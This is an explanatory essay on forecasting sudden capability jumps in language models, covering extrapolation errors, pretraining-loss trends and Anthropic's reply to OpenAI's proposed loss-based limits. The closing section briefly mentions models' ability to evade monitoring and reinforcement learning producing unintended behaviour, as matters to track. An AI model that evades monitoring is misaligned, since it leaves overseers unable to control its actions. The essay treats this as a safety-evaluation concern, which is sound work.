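Extrapolation can fail even without noise. In Barak and colleagues' idealised network for three hidden coordinates, each hidden weight follows v = 1/(1 − s), where s is the elapsed time as a fraction of the time the weight takes to become infinite. At s = 10% and s = 20%, v is 1.11 and 1.25. A straight line through these points predicts about 2.3 at s = 99%, and an exponential curve predicts about 3.2, but the true value is 100.

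A researcher who knew the growth law would plot 1/v instead. It falls in a straight line, from 0.9 to 0.8 between the same two checkpoints, and extending that line to zero predicts the end time exactly. But the prediction is sensitive to small errors. If the second reading were 0.81 or 0.79 instead of 0.80, the predicted end would move to 110% or 92% of the true time.

For most skills in a language model, nobody knows what curve their growth follows. A forecaster has to guess the curve from its early part, where linear growth, exponential growth and a sudden take-off look much the same.

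### From a forecast to a score

Suppose the extrapolation goes well, and a forecaster predicts that a model will get each token right with probability 0.93, give or take 0.03. Under the p^L formula, the chance of a fully correct answer is then:

| Probability per token | Ten-token answer | Hundred-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.93 | 48% | 0.07% |
| 0.96 | 66% | 1.7% |

A forecast of per-token accuracy that is correct to within about 3% can still leave the score on ten-token answers anywhere from 35% to 66%. For hundred-token answers, the top of the range is more than 600 times the bottom.

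The same forecast is better at predicting when the jump will come. If p rises evenly from 0.5 to 1 over 100,000 steps, an error of 0.03 in p corresponds to 6,000 steps. The forecaster would expect the model to start getting half of all ten-token answers right between steps 81,000 and 93,000, and the true step is about 87,000. That is precise enough for a developer who wants tests ready in time, but not for one who needs to know the score at step 87,000.

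The link between the quantity and the score can be even weaker on multiple-choice questions, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A forecaster would have to predict those too.

### Measures found after the jump

Most evidence that internal measures give early warning is retrospective, because researchers started from a known jump and looked for something that had changed before it. Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies for restricted loss from the fully trained network. Chen and colleagues knew which attention patterns to look for because earlier researchers had found them in trained copies of BERT. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have mostly matched changes in the local learning coefficient to known structures after training was over.

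Some measures need less hindsight. Anyone can compute the largest weight change in a parity network, or probe an addition network for the carry, without knowing how the run will end. But the researchers who did had chosen tasks they expected to produce a plateau and a drop.

A study that includes only skills that jumped can't measure false alarms. Suppose a developer tracks 1,000 skills, 20 of which will jump within the next 10,000 steps. An alarm based on the network's internals goes off for 90% of those 20 and for 5% of the others. A retrospective study of the 20 jumps would show that the alarm went off for 18 of them. In use, it would also go off for 49 skills that weren't about to jump, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

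In a prospective test, before the run reaches the steps where the jump is expected, the researcher writes down that range of steps, which measure they will use and what level will count as an alarm. Afterwards, they report every alarm and every miss. They also need to compare the forecast with a simple baseline, such as assuming that the jump will come at the same step as in the previous run. An internal measure that predicts the jump no better than this baseline may still help explain it.

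### Forecasts that use smaller models or other tasks

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, came closer to a real forecast. They asked whether models that score at chance on a task can reveal that a larger model will do better. Their method relies on the observation that fine-tuning a model on a task moves the jump towards weaker models:

1. Take several small models and fine-tune each on the task, using different amounts of task data.
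2. Record where the scores rise above chance. With more task data, the rise comes at a smaller scale.
3. Fit a curve to the way this point moves with the amount of data, and extend the curve to models that get no fine-tuning, only a few examples in the prompt.

Researchers could in some cases correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would score above chance on four standard benchmarks, which included exam questions and school maths problems.

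Fine-tuning supplies much of what a forecast needs. It measures the score on the task itself, which is closely tied to behaviour, and it can be used while models are still at chance. But developers must already suspect a particular ability and have examples of it to train on, so the method gives no warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test.

A factor of four is also modest. If a developer increases the number of weights and the amount of text in equal proportion, four times the compute doubles each. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic came between two versions that differed 13-fold in weights. Snell and colleagues also knew there was a jump to predict, because larger public models had already shown it on the benchmarks they chose. But they based their prediction only on the small models, which makes it much stronger evidence than a measure picked afterwards.

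The Implicit Curriculum paper, from April 2026, reports that language models acquire skills in a consistent order during training, and that the training trajectories of held-out tasks can be predicted from those of other tasks. These findings are more directly relevant to a single training curve than comparisons of finished models are. If the order is stable, a developer has reason to start testing for a skill once the model shows the skills that usually come just before it.

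A stable order doesn't show when the next skill will appear, though. Suppose skills always arrive in the order A, B, C, and a run reaches A at step 10,000 and B at step 20,000. C could still arrive at step 30,000 or step 300,000. Predicted trajectories do help with timing, but they probably work best for tasks similar to those already measured. An unfamiliar ability has no established place in the order, and a warning would be most useful for abilities of that kind.

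### The loss figures from OpenAI

The largest recent case for using hidden progress to forecast came from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents the company's measurements of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in this kind of prediction is key to understanding how AI advances.

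The published quantity is log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token, so e^(−loss) gives the typical probability of the right token, in the sense of a geometric mean. The table combines that conversion with the loss levels listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026):

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
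|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Window in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These small changes multiply over a long text. A difference of 0.15 per token, like the one between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, makes a given 1,000-token program about 10^65 times as likely. But we couldn't predict from either number that the gain would show up as new mathematics.

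These figures compare models by date of release or evaluation, not checkpoints from one training run, so a bend in the graph can't show that any network learned something abruptly. The data are still relevant to forecasting, because we can use them to check whether a smooth quantity stays on its trend and whether its level predicts which abilities to expect.

### The trend changed

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

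On the first line, a fall of 0.022 a year from about 0.9 at the beginning of 2026 would have reached 0.76 in about 2032, but OpenAI had a model at that level before the end of 2026. The next fall, from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68, would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

The exact ratio is less reliable than the finding that the slope changed, because the earlier slope it divides by is very small. If the earlier slope had been 0.030 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 5.2. Only a few models came out after the breakpoint, and the fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

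Calendar time is also a poor axis for this purpose. Two companies using identical methods will see different slopes if one doubles its training spending each year and the other triples it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the new models lay on the old curve there, someone who knew OpenAI's spending plans could have predicted the acceleration. If they lay below it, the company had found better methods, which are much harder to foresee. Pachocki allows for another such surprise, writing that a similar avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

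### Whether the bend is an artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

One possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model's loss is 0.91 per token on a 1,000-token file, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the file into 950 tokens and the total stays the same, the loss per token rises to 0.96, although the model predicts the file equally well. That increase of 0.05 is more than two years of progress at the old rate.

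This could have made the early trend look too flat and so inflated the ratio of 7.1. It can't by itself explain a break in February 2026, because the change of tokenizer came long before.

Another worry is that the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. Developers have emphasized code more in recent models, so loss on code may have fallen faster than loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov checked this on 19 public reasoning models, using three datasets each of web text, code and miscellaneous text. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture hardly affected the results.

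That is only partly reassuring. Ivanov also found that losses on individual datasets did not always agree as closely, and OpenAI's test set is a single dataset. A strong correlation across 19 models from other developers also doesn't rule out a change of emphasis at OpenAI in early 2026. Measuring the same 13 models on ordinary prose, using loss per character instead of per token, would address both concerns.

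### Which abilities come at which loss

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show what the model can do at that loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis".

A claim that sweeping is hard to check, but the published figures show why such predictions are difficult. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss. Their abilities differ a great deal despite the similar loss.

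Pachocki's level of 0.76 for groundbreaking mathematics is a retrospective observation about one company's model. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, made in public before anyone outside the company could check it. But "transformative capabilities" is so vague that a generous judge would find some in almost any strong new model. A proper test would require OpenAI to name specific tasks, the scores it expects on them at 0.70, and the results that would count as a failure.

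The levels also don't apply to other companies' models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. A loss of 0.76 on Anthropic's scale would have no particular connection with mathematics.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI in December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems and is rewarded for good results.

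Kaplan's comparison sets OpenAI's loss figures beside Anthropic's own index of general ability. The scores below come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, and the loss values from a Chinese commentary, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
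| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three models with practically the same loss have scores that span 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 both score higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses, but their scores differed less, at 130 and 140.

Despite the table, loss still seems useful for comparing models that went through similar later training, but of little use for comparing models that didn't. For example, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the heavy reinforcement learning that OpenAI came to use in its main models, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. A forecaster would also need a measure of the later training, and nobody has published a long record of one.

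Ivanov estimated how quickly the relationship between loss and ability changes. A linear formula with two inputs, a model's loss and its release date, accounted for 90% of the variance in the 19 models' scores on a general index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress would not have shown up in the loss. A forecaster who fitted the relationship to models from January 2025 and applied it to models from July 2026 would underestimate their scores by about 10 points.

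Ivanov warns that this result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. It is still direct evidence against assuming that an ability always appears at the same loss.

The later stage can also change the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration in three of its four metrics, around the time when reasoning models arrived and companies began to use more reinforcement learning. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on the kind of task in this benchmark, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted later progress on that index but not on the other three metrics.

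### When a forecast becomes a limit

Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not go past each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This would give companies a reason to influence the loss, and loss may stop predicting ability once they try to change it.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite average loss because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, yet it could be as capable as any other.

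Kaplan also expects that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. If so, the limit would weaken the link it relies on. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the behaviour that people worry about, but they are taken on finished or nearly finished models, so they give less warning than a loss curve could.

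### Abrupt changes with a known trigger

An abrupt change can be easy to predict if people know what triggers it. Water freezes suddenly, but people can use the temperature, its trend and the freezing point to predict roughly when a lake will start to freeze, even if nothing is gradually growing in the water beforehand.

The clearest case of a predictable abrupt change in training is the drop in loss when the learning rate falls. The developer schedules the cut in advance, and Tissue and colleagues' formula, fitted to short runs, also predicts the size and shape of the drop in longer runs.

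Earlier training runs can take the place of a theory in predicting when a network will change abruptly. The 30 networks that Chen, Wang and colleagues trained on modular addition all finished learning within 12 epochs of one another. After watching a few of these runs, an observer could predict when the next network would jump to within about 4%, without examining its internals or knowing how it adds. For predicting the timing of the jump, the earlier runs are as good as most progress measures could be.

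Some triggers are thresholds in another quantity, such as loss. Du and colleagues' models began to improve on certain exam questions when their loss fell to about 2.2. If the threshold is the same for a new model trained on the same kind of data, we can predict when its scores on those questions will begin to rise by forecasting its loss. This prediction fails if the tokenizer or the data change, or if later training produces the ability in another way.

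Developers of the largest models can seldom use repeated runs to predict abrupt changes, because they train each model once and alter the recipe for the next. But they know some triggers that outsiders don't, such as when reinforcement learning will begin and which tasks it will include. They can therefore expect ability on those tasks to rise soon afterwards, even if the pretraining loss shows no sign of it. They have much less basis for predicting how large the rise will be, or which abilities that weren't trained will improve with it.
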